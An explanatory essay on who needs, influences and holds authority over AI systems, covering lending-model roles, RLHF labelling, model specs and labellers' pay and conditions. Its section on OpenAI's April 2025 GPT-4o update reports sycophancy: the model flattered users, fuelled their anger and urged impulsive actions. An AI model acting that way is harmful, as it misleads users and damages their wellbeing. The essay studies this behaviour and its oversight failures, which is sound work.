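# Being Needed by an AI System and Having Authority over It

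## What is the difference between being needed by an AI system and having authority over it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people at most stages. Workers label the examples from which a model learns, strangers supply the text and pictures used in its training, and staff approve or correct its outputs once it is running. Being needed in these ways does not by itself allow people to decide what the system does. A person is needed by a process if it would produce no output without that person's contribution. A person has authority over it if they hold a recognised right to settle a question about it, so that others have to follow the decision even if they disagree.

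To build a modern AI system, a developer typically needs data from very large numbers of people. Workers then label the data or give feedback on a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for chatbots, they rank outputs, the developer fits a second model to the rankings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. When a company puts the model into a product, it needs people to test the model and choose its uses. In operation, the model produces outputs by itself unless its designers have built in a step that waits for a person. According to *Making Data Work Count* (2023), labellers also check outputs at this stage and stand in for the system when it breaks down.

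### Four people around a lending model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small loans. The model compares each applicant with past borrowers to estimate the chance of default, and approves the application if that chance is below a fixed level. Four people are involved.

Before the bank's loan model existed, a labeller working for a contractor read old loan files and tagged each loan as good or bad. Some tags required judgement, as when a borrower paid late every month but paid in full. A past customer took out a loan nine years ago, and the bank used her file, along with about 200,000 others, to train the model without telling her. A clerk opens each application that the model has passed and clicks "approve". No money leaves the bank until she does, but her instructions are to click whenever the documents are complete. A risk officer reads a monthly report on the model's errors and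 is allowed to suspend the model. In most months she does nothing, and the loans go out without her involvement.

Of the four, only the clerk is needed for each loan. The labeller and the past customer have influence. Influence here means any causal effect on an outcome, intended or not, with or without a right to decide. If the labeller had tagged the late payers' loans as bad, the model would now reject more applicants like them. The customer's record also shifts the model's estimates, but imperceptibly. Neither person can decide anything, since the bank was free to overrule the tags and never asked the customer.

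The risk officer has authority because the lending department stops using the model when she suspends it. Philosophers distinguish this practical authority from the authority of an expert. *Authority* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while the directive of a practical authority is a reason to do something. If the bank's statistician reports that the model has become less accurate, colleagues have a reason to believe it. The officer's order gives them a reason to act because she holds the office, even if they think the order is wrong. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses "authority" in much the same sense and finds it implausible that a lone labeller has any authority merely by being a labeller.

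Authority also has a scope, and people with authority over the same AI system can control very different amounts of what it does. The risk officer can suspend the model but cannot set the interest rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which a radiologist changes a single report that an AI tool has written, a clinical lead suspends the tool, and a governance committee limits it to certain groups of patients.

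Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The clerk has very little. If she refuses to click until the bank raises her pay, the bank can give her log-in to a colleague the same afternoon. A labeller with a rare skill may do better, for example if she is the only one on the contractor's list who can read farm accounts. She has no authority, and she is not needed in the strict sense, since the bank could build its model without her. But the model would be worse, so she can ask for more money. The risk officer has considerable authority but cannot use it to bargain, because she would lose her job if she threatened to suspend the model unless the bank paid her more.

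Responsibility here means having to answer for an outcome, by explaining it or by taking the blame. When a loan goes bad, the clerk's name is on the file, although she had no right to refuse the loan. Responsibility can fall on people even further from the decision than she is. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs in three fields, describes one arrangement in which the AI system made the consequential decision and workers had to explain it to customers. In another, clinicians received suggestions from software and kept both the final decision and the accountability for it. The study attributes authority in the customer-service arrangement to "the system". Attributing it to the employer, who chose to let the system's output stand, would be more exact, because a right has to belong to someone who can use it or give it up.

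### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use cause and effect to define two positions a person can have in a decision process. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution. The clerk is in the loop because each application waits until she acts. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces outputs by default without them, but they could prevent, change or override an output, or the process itself. The risk officer is on the loop, since lending continues until she acts. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

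A small change of rules can turn one into the other. Engineers have long graded automation on a scale. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. On the scale this is one more step towards machine control, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change of kind. The bank example shows why. Under the present rule, no loans go out while the clerk is at lunch. If the bank changed the rule so that each loan went out after an hour unless she objected, the loans would go out in her absence.

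A person can act as a gate without thinking about what she approves. Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if an output cannot take effect until that person endorses it, "however routine" the endorsement has become. That does not make the person an overseer, whom they define as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks. The clerk's instructions leave her no room to do this. Baum and Laux allow that one person may hold both roles, but as separate jobs. A switch can be effective even when nobody uses it. If the risk officer has read the report and found nothing wrong, her inaction changes no loan, but she would have stopped the model if she had found a serious fault.

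Other writers rank the positions differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common three-part wording, in which people approve each decision (in the loop), watch for exceptions (on the loop) or set objectives and review overall results (over the loop). It treats approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but acknowledges that this becomes rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review an AI's answers to students, adopts Baum and Laux's terms and concludes that a gate passed routinely "supplies no oversight at all". The first view fits a clerk who reads every file and may refuse it, since she has closer control than any risk officer. The second fits a clerk who has orders to click; she has no control, and a bank that pointed to her as its safeguard would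 be misleading its customers.

Many software developers have recently gone from approving an AI system's actions one by one to stepping in only when they choose. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask the user's permission before each action, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how many users had stopped reading the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and most actions no longer required the user's approval. Users could still interrupt the program or return to manual approval, so they kept their authority over it after it stopped needing them at each step.

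Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) against 5% for new users. These are one company's figures for its own product, and people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may differ from those who only try it. Still, the two trends together suggest that many experienced users had chosen to supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action, and had not simply stopped paying attention.

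Whether someone is a gate or a switch does not determine what they have a right to decide. A judge who consults a software risk score before ruling on parole is a gate in one of Baum and Laux's examples, and has the right to make that ruling. The bank's clerk has the same causal position but no such right. An intruder who broke into the bank's servers could turn the model off, and would therefore fit the definition of a switch, but would have no right to do so. Baum and Laux accept this. They offer the two terms as descriptions, and hold that a person also needs capacity, information and authority to exercise effective oversight.

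### The same terms in training

Baum and Laux's definitions cover only systems in operation. They note that people use "human in the loop" for very different roles, including that of a labeller who repeatedly supplies tags at a learning program's request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation it meant a person who prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning a person whose input helps to train the model. A company that promises to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean an officer who can refuse to fire or a worker who draws boxes around pedestrians in photographs.

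The definitions also apply to training if we treat it as the process and the finished model as its output. Together, the bank's labellers are a gate, because this model learns from their tags and could not exist without them. A manager who can halt the training run or throw out a batch of tags is a switch.

But the labellers differ from the clerk in an important way, because their influence outlasts the bank's need for them. The bank needs the clerk for every loan but the labellers only until the model is finished. After that they could all leave, and the model would still score applicants according to the labellers' judgement of late payers until the bank trained a new one.

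Whether a person is needed depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The driver is neither during emergency braking, though a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand has some control of a different kind.

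### Four combinations

A person can be needed or not, and can have authority or not, and working roles exist for all four combinations.

Under California law, some medical professionals are both needed and have authority. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) regulates how health insurers use AI and other software to review requests for treatment. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. The insurer cannot lawfully refuse a request on those grounds without that person, who has the formal right to decide, however much control they have in practice. Other staff may approve requests.

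People who shut the doors of driverless taxis are needed by the system but have no authority over it. If a passenger leaves a door open, a taxi run by the American company Waymo cannot drive on until somebody closes it, but that person has no say in where the taxi goes. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Atlanta that alerts nearby drivers for the delivery company DoorDash, and payments of up to $24 a door offered to workers in Los Angeles.

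Real banks have people much like the risk officer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American bank regulators, recommends that experts challenge a bank's models throughout their use. The experts should be independent enough to stay objective and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Their job doesn't require them to work on individual loans. The guidance is not binding and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, but it does cover conventional lending models.

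| | Has authority | Has no authority |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Physician who decides whether a Californian insurer may refuse treatment. At the invented bank: nobody | Gig worker who shuts a robotaxi's door. At the invented bank: the clerk |
| Not needed | Expert with the standing to get a bank's model changed. At the invented bank: the risk officer | Worker who must explain the system's decision to a customer. At the invented bank: the past customer |

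The bank could easily give the clerk authority over the loans for which she is already needed. It would have to let her refuse a loan on her own judgement and make the lending department accept the refusal, but it would not have to change the software. If the bank instead automated her click, she would no longer be needed and would still have no authority. Similarly, Waymo and DoorDash say that future Waymo vehicles should have doors that close automatically, which would end the need for door-closers. A technical improvement can end the need for a person, but a person's authority ends only when someone in the organisation takes it away or starts ignoring it.

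### Needed as a group, replaceable as individuals

Waymo needs somebody to shut the door, and any nearby driver will do. Many of the people AI systems depend on are in this position, because the system needs some people who can do their job but no particular one of them. To tell which kind of need is involved, one can imagine removing a single person and letting the company look for a substitute, then removing everyone who could do the job. If one labeller is removed, the contractor assigns her files to another, but if all of them are removed, the bank has no tags and no model.

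The difference complicates Baum and Laux's definition, which refers to a single human without whom no output can occur. Taken literally, the definition would exclude the clerk whenever a colleague could click in her place. It makes more sense if it describes a post rather than a particular person. The bank's process needs someone to do the clerk's job, but the bank can still replace her whenever it likes.

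The distinction directly affects people's pay and conditions. *Making Data Work Count* calls annotation indispensable to AI development, but also notes that the online platforms that handle much of it restrict workers' bargaining power by design, often with a "race to the bottom" in wages. Both can be true because the work is indispensable but each worker has many substitutes. The labellers could in principle threaten to stop work together, if they could find one another and the contractor could not get the work done elsewhere. The past customers cannot make even that threat, because the bank already has their files and they do not know it used them.

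## Whose judgement does an AI system learn from human labels?

The bank's labeller sorted old loans into good and bad, and the bank could check her labels against what the borrowers repaid. People who label data for chatbots often answer questions that no such record can settle, such as which of two replies to an anxious user is kinder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the values a chatbot learns from these answers also depend on the developer, who chooses the labellers, writes their instructions, decides whose answers to keep and sets how strongly the model follows them.

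### Who decides at each step

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case of a model trained on human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to these rankings. Finally, the reward model scored the main model's answers to another 31,000 prompts, without any labeller taking part.

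The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To choose them, the researchers marked texts for sensitive content and ranked outputs, then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels and rankings. They also graded sample answers that the candidates wrote. The flexible cutoffs were 75% agreement and a score of six out of seven for the written answers. Tests like these use gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the client has already fixed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with experts as a common test for choosing which labellers to keep.

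A 75% cutoff is demanding when the questions are matters of taste. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If the two tasks were similarly hard, a candidate could have failed the test despite being just as consistent as the people who set it.

The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In both stages, the labellers were ranking by their client's priorities. InstructGPT often hedged in reply to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly an unwanted effect of telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

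Customers also had some influence, because most of the prompts in the ranking and reinforcement steps came from people trying earlier versions of the model. OpenAI had picked many of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A developer could send each comparison to several people and decide how to count split votes, but to save money the researchers sent most comparisons to only one contractor each. For those comparisons, nobody could see whether other labellers would have disagreed.

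Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of their 40 contractors. They hired a second group, without the screening test, and its members preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model's appeal went beyond the original team, but weaker evidence about the wider public, because both groups came from the same two suppliers and were paid to work to OpenAI's specification. The researchers also write that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the labellers and customers.

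### What happens to a minority view

Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer output A to output B. InstructGPT's reward model used a standard formula to connect such preferences to scores. If the scores are rA and rB, then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 100%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores so that the predicted probabilities match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Here the best fit is a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Anyone who knows the gap can still work out that 30% of the labellers disagreed.

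The minority is lost in the next step. If training only rewarded high scores, the ideal result would be a model that always produced A, however small the gap. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, known as the KL penalty, and multiply it by a weight, β. The model that best balances score against penalty follows this rule:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((rA − rB)/β)

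With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800. If the model was equally likely to produce either output before training, it would produce B about once in 4,800 answers afterward.

| Penalty weight β | Training multiplies the odds of A by | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

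All four rows start from the same votes. The developer chooses the weight, and the labellers may not know it exists. Real training is messier, because a model has a vast number of possible outputs and the developer usually stops before reaching the ideal balance. But a low weight still pushes a moderate majority towards near-unanimity.

Following the majority of labellers is often what everybody wants. If 70% of labellers recognise the correct dose of a medicine and 30% make a mistake, a model that gave the wrong dose in three answers out of ten would be dangerous. But if labellers split the same way over whether a joke is cruel, the 30% may not be mistaken. The formula treats both cases alike, because the reward model receives only the labellers' choices, not their reasons.

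### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether the 30% are mistaken or have a view that should count depends on why the developer consulted labellers. Coyne sets out three possible roles for labellers, which he calls models of annotation. In the extension model, labellers apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, they settle the question because of who they are, much as a legislature does.

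The difference shows when designers disagree with a labeller. Under extension, they can overrule her because she was trying to answer as they would. Under evidence, they would be irrational to ignore her, although they may decide that other evidence is stronger. Under authority, her group's decision gives them a reason to change the system even if they still think the decision is wrong. Coyne holds that labellers have this kind of authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to it.

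Each role calls for a different way of organizing the work. Coyne divides evidence into two kinds because facts and community standards need different handling.

| Role of labellers | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Gold questions, and agreement between labellers | A single yes or no is usually enough |
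| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Agreement between labellers | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | By whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

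Coyne argues that a developer cannot combine extension and authority in one pipeline. In his account, labellers have authority because they represent the public independently of the designers' wishes. They lose that independence if the developer picks people who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrides them when they stray. A company that did all this and then called its labellers the voice of the public would be either mistaken about its own process or misleading people.

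One might object that labellers never have this independence, since the developer always writes the questions and can end the job. Coyne answers that organisations often set up bodies with authority over themselves and then don't interfere, as governments do with independent agencies. This works only if the developer doesn't interfere even when it dislikes the result. He can also allow some screening. Courts screen jurors for bias without undermining the jury's authority, but they don't ask whether a juror would reach the same verdict as the judge. A developer could likewise reject labellers who don't read the task, as long as it doesn't reject any for their answers.

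Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, chiefly because the researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Their agreement tests also support this reading, but he finds some elements that do not fit it. The researchers asked candidate labellers which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, which makes sense only if labellers know something the researchers don't. The instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" also leaves labellers to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience.

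Anthropic's researchers ran their labelling differently. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. They assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were, not on whether they agreed with anyone about which reply was better. They reasoned that people who wrote well would also have better judgement. They mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but told them that "lying isn't helpful".

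Coyne treats this as the evidence model. It gave the most productive workers a lot of influence, because about 20 people's understanding of "harmless" shaped most of the data. But they had no authority, since Anthropic had chosen to leave words such as "harmless" undefined and could have defined them at any time. It also banned a few workers whose data it judged very poor.

Coyne recommends giving labellers different roles for different questions. The designers may reasonably decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral. Knowledgeable labellers should check medical doses, and a sample of the community should judge whether it is offensive to reproduce the swear words in a popular song. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 American presidential election, he favours the authority model. The proposal would stop developers from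 treating real disagreement as error, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight each set of answers gets when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests using the same three models to set those weights. A developer that gave the public authority over political questions but set the weights itself could still leave the public with almost no influence.

### AI graders and written rules

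Developers now also use rankings made by a language model, in a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne reports that early studies found this method much cheaper than human feedback and about as good or better on benchmarks. In Constitutional AI, a version of the method, the grading model applies a written list of principles. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution of its Claude models directly in training, to generate artificial training data and to rank responses. Anthropic describes the document, *Claude’s Constitution*, as "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says all other guidance and training should be consistent with it.

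According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. A program can check some of this without a labeller, for instance when a mathematics problem has a known answer. OpenAI also has in-house experts try out each new model before launch. The company chooses the signals and how much each one counts, which is the same kind of power as setting the penalty weight, but with more settings to choose.

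Neither company's account gives the share of each ingredient, so it is hard to tell how far AI graders had replaced ordinary labellers by 2026. Labellers' judgement can also still influence the AI graders that replace them. OpenAI built an AI grader in 2025 to apply its written rules, and warned that earlier training on human preference data had probably affected how the grader interpreted those rules.

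Written rules change who has the most influence. A principle such as "avoid harm" is so vague that whoever applies it decides most of what it means, and in 2022 that was often a crowdworker. Coyne observes that the principles in a constitution are usually specific enough to reflect some of the designers' preferences. A grading model then applies them, using what it learned from its training text. The designers no longer have to persuade 40 contractors to agree with them, and a contractor who disagrees has fewer chances to affect the result.

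### Who may instruct a model

The same documents set out whose instructions a finished model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks them in a chain of command:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and its policies, and which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set.
3. Instructions from developers who build products on the model.
4. Instructions from users.
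5. Guidelines, which are defaults that the context of a conversation can override.

Sources such as quoted text and tool output rank below these and have no authority. If a user pastes in an email that contains the sentence "send this to everyone you know", the model should treat that sentence as information, not as an instruction, unless the user asks the model to follow it.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The broad division of power remains. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions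 line by line and judged the new one similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic has a similar arrangement, with three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users.

Labellers are on neither list. Someone who ranked thousands of outputs to train ChatGPT may instruct it only as a user, with the same authority as someone who opened it a minute ago. OpenAI delegates that limited authority to users and can change its limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company makes such changes. Anyone who works there can propose one, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Public criticism has led to many revisions, but the company decides which criticisms to accept.

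### Attempts to give outsiders a say

Some researchers have tried to keep minority views from being lost when labels are averaged. Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022, and Coyne counts it among the few clear examples of the authority model. Their method predicts how each labeller would respond. Whoever uses it then chooses which groups should decide, and in what proportions, as if filling the seats of a jury. A website that filters abusive comments could give more seats to the people the abuse targets. The disagreement stays visible, but the person running the filter, not the jury, has to decide explicitly whose view prevails.

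Collective Constitutional AI has an outside group, chosen to be representative, write the principles that an AI applies, so the AI extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'. Writing principles comes closer to authority than labelling does, because the group sets general rules instead of only answering the developer's questions. The group would have full authority only if the developer had also committed to using those rules in the models it sells.

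For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave, after pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI grader rank the same replies according to its Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the grader about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

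The 80% does not show public approval of the Spec, because participants never read it. They judged prompts and replies that OpenAI had selected. The grader had also learned from human preferences, which may have brought its judgements closer to the participants' than the Spec's text alone would have.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. An AI model looked for patterns and tested possible amendments, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also stated that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the chain of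 command. There is a case for this, because a thousand people ranking separate replies have not considered how a rule would work across hundreds of millions of conversations. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide what to do with it.

### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, even though its own expert testers had doubts about the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI later said that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

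One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press these buttons are in effect unpaid labellers who receive no instructions or screening, and they sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, as saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback.

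Before the launch, the update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the test results and user feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The decision to launch was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, some testers were more worried about tone and style, and a company that stopped every launch over vague unease would release very little. But OpenAI's trials with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a reward signal in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in them. The expert testers were the only group in a position to notice the problem by other means, and OpenAI had no specific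 test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion.

The testers also lacked the status that some automated tests had. OpenAI described its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning a bad result could hold up a launch, but called the experts' sessions "vibe checks". The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

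OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Under these rules, testers' unease would count for much more than it did in April 2025. But the testers did not get a veto, so someone else at OpenAI still decides whether their doubts are serious enough to stop a release.

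## How much control do data labellers have over their work?

Data labellers have little say over a finished chatbot, and most also have little control over their own work. Most can choose their tasks or hours to some degree, but they have very little say in the rules for those tasks, their pay or how clients will use the results.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in 2005, and it became the model for later platforms. A client wrote the task, set the price and decided which workers could see it. Any eligible worker could accept the task and submit an answer, which the client had up to 30 days to approve or reject. If the client rejected the answer, the worker received no pay, but the client could still keep and use the answer. Amazon took a fee and generally stayed out of disputes.

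Suppose the bank with the lending model had posted its old loan files there at five cents each. A worker who tags two files a minute would earn $6 an hour working nonstop. If she spends 20 minutes of each hour looking for tasks, she earns $4, and if the bank also rejects one file in ten, she earns $3.60. She can leave for another client but cannot make the bank explain its rejections. Each rejection also lowers her approval rating, which other clients use to decide who may see their tasks.

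Real earnings were often lower. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) used records of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plug-in. With unpaid time included, the median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Some workers clicked at random, and a client with 100,000 answers could not inspect each one. But Amazon's rules also let clients reject careful work, because nobody independent reviewed rejections. A client could send one file to several people and pay only those who gave the majority answer. A careful worker who disagreed with the majority would then lose her pay as well as her influence on the model.

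Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, asked workers on the site what a workers' bill of rights should contain. Of the 67 who replied, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections and 26 wanted faster payment. The researchers then built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers rate clients on communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. Other workers saw the ratings next to a client's tasks before accepting any.

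*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) found that the ratings carried useful information. The researchers did tasks for clients with different ratings, and those with good ratings paid about 40% more per hour of work, because their tasks took less time and they rejected fewer answers. When the researchers posted tasks under accounts with different ratings, the accounts with good ratings attracted workers faster. A client who needed many workers quickly therefore had a reason to treat them well.

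Turkopticon helped workers decide whether to accept a task, which was a decision they already controlled. It could not overturn a rejection or raise a price, and a client with a bad rating could still hire people who had not installed Turkopticon or who badly needed the money. Workers came closer to making rules on another site, Dynamo, where they drafted guidelines for academic clients on fair pay and fair rejection, though clients could choose not to follow them (Salehi et al., *We Are Dynamo*, 2015).

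### Flexible hours and fixed instructions

Many labellers value the work for its flexibility. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) gave a name to the human labour behind software that looks automatic. They spent five years studying four platforms in the United States and India through interviews, surveys and experiments. Many of the workers they met wanted to choose their own hours and projects, often because they were caring for relatives or because the local jobs were worse. Workers also helped each other in ways the platforms had not planned, by sharing good tasks, explaining confusing instructions and warning one another about bad clients.

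Workers had this flexibility only as long as the platform let them work. Gray and Suri describe workers who lost their accounts, and sometimes the earnings in them, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Well-paid tasks also went quickly, so people who were free to work at any hour often had to be at their screens when a client posted one.

Workers had less freedom over how to do a task. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms used by Venezuelan workers and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents, held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and observed the work. They concluded that clients imposed their view of the world on the data through the instructions, and that workers who depended on the income had strong reasons to comply even when the categories made little sense to them.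 For example, if a form offers only the racial categories of the American census, a labeller in Caracas must fit every face into one of them, even if she thinks the categories are wrong, and the finished dataset will not record her disagreement.

Clients have good reasons to fix the instructions. If each labeller uses their own idea of "offensive", a client cannot tell whether two labels differ because the texts differ or because the labellers do. Written rules also protect workers, since a client who has published a standard cannot as easily reject an answer for breaking an unwritten one. These are reasons for everyone on a project to apply the same rules, but not for the client to write them alone or for labellers to have no way to report a rule that fits their cases badly. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had a chat room for questions about the rules, but OpenAI's researchers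 decided the answers.

Low pay makes it harder to turn down work even in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour, or about $22,600 a year, and 86% worried about paying their bills. A union is more likely to reach dissatisfied workers, so these figures may not represent all data workers.

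### Sama in Nairobi

Outsourcing companies give labellers a regular wage and an on-site manager, which removes some of the risks of platform work. Sama, an American company with a large office in Nairobi, began in 2008 as a social enterprise offering digital jobs to people from poor communities, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. Meta, the owner of Facebook, first hired Sama in 2017 to label data (Vota, 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*). By 2019, Sama was also moderating Facebook posts.

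The jobs raised incomes. Vota reports an experiment in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly divided 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training into groups. Those who received training and a referral to Sama's office later earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and women earned 60% more. Those who received only the training had no measurable gain after two and a half years. The benefit therefore came from access to the job and depended on Sama's clients continuing to buy the work.

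Critics and defenders of Sama's wages have often described similar sums differently. The economists found that Sama's office staff earned about $301 a month with benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's legal minimum for formal jobs. At 45 hours a week, that is about $1.50 an hour, the same as the lowest wage TIME magazine reported for moderators in 2022. Sama told reporters that it paid four times the local minimum, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had argued that much higher pay would "distort local labor markets".

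In 2019, more than 100 moderators at Sama, who called themselves the Alliance, petitioned for higher wages, better conditions and more openness about what the job involved, and threatened to strike, according to Collective Action in Tech, which records campaigns by technology workers. TechCabal's *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators* (2022) reports that Sama flew two executives from San Francisco to Nairobi. The company then dismissed the group's leader, Daniel Motaung, who was preparing to register a union, and told other participants that they were expendable.

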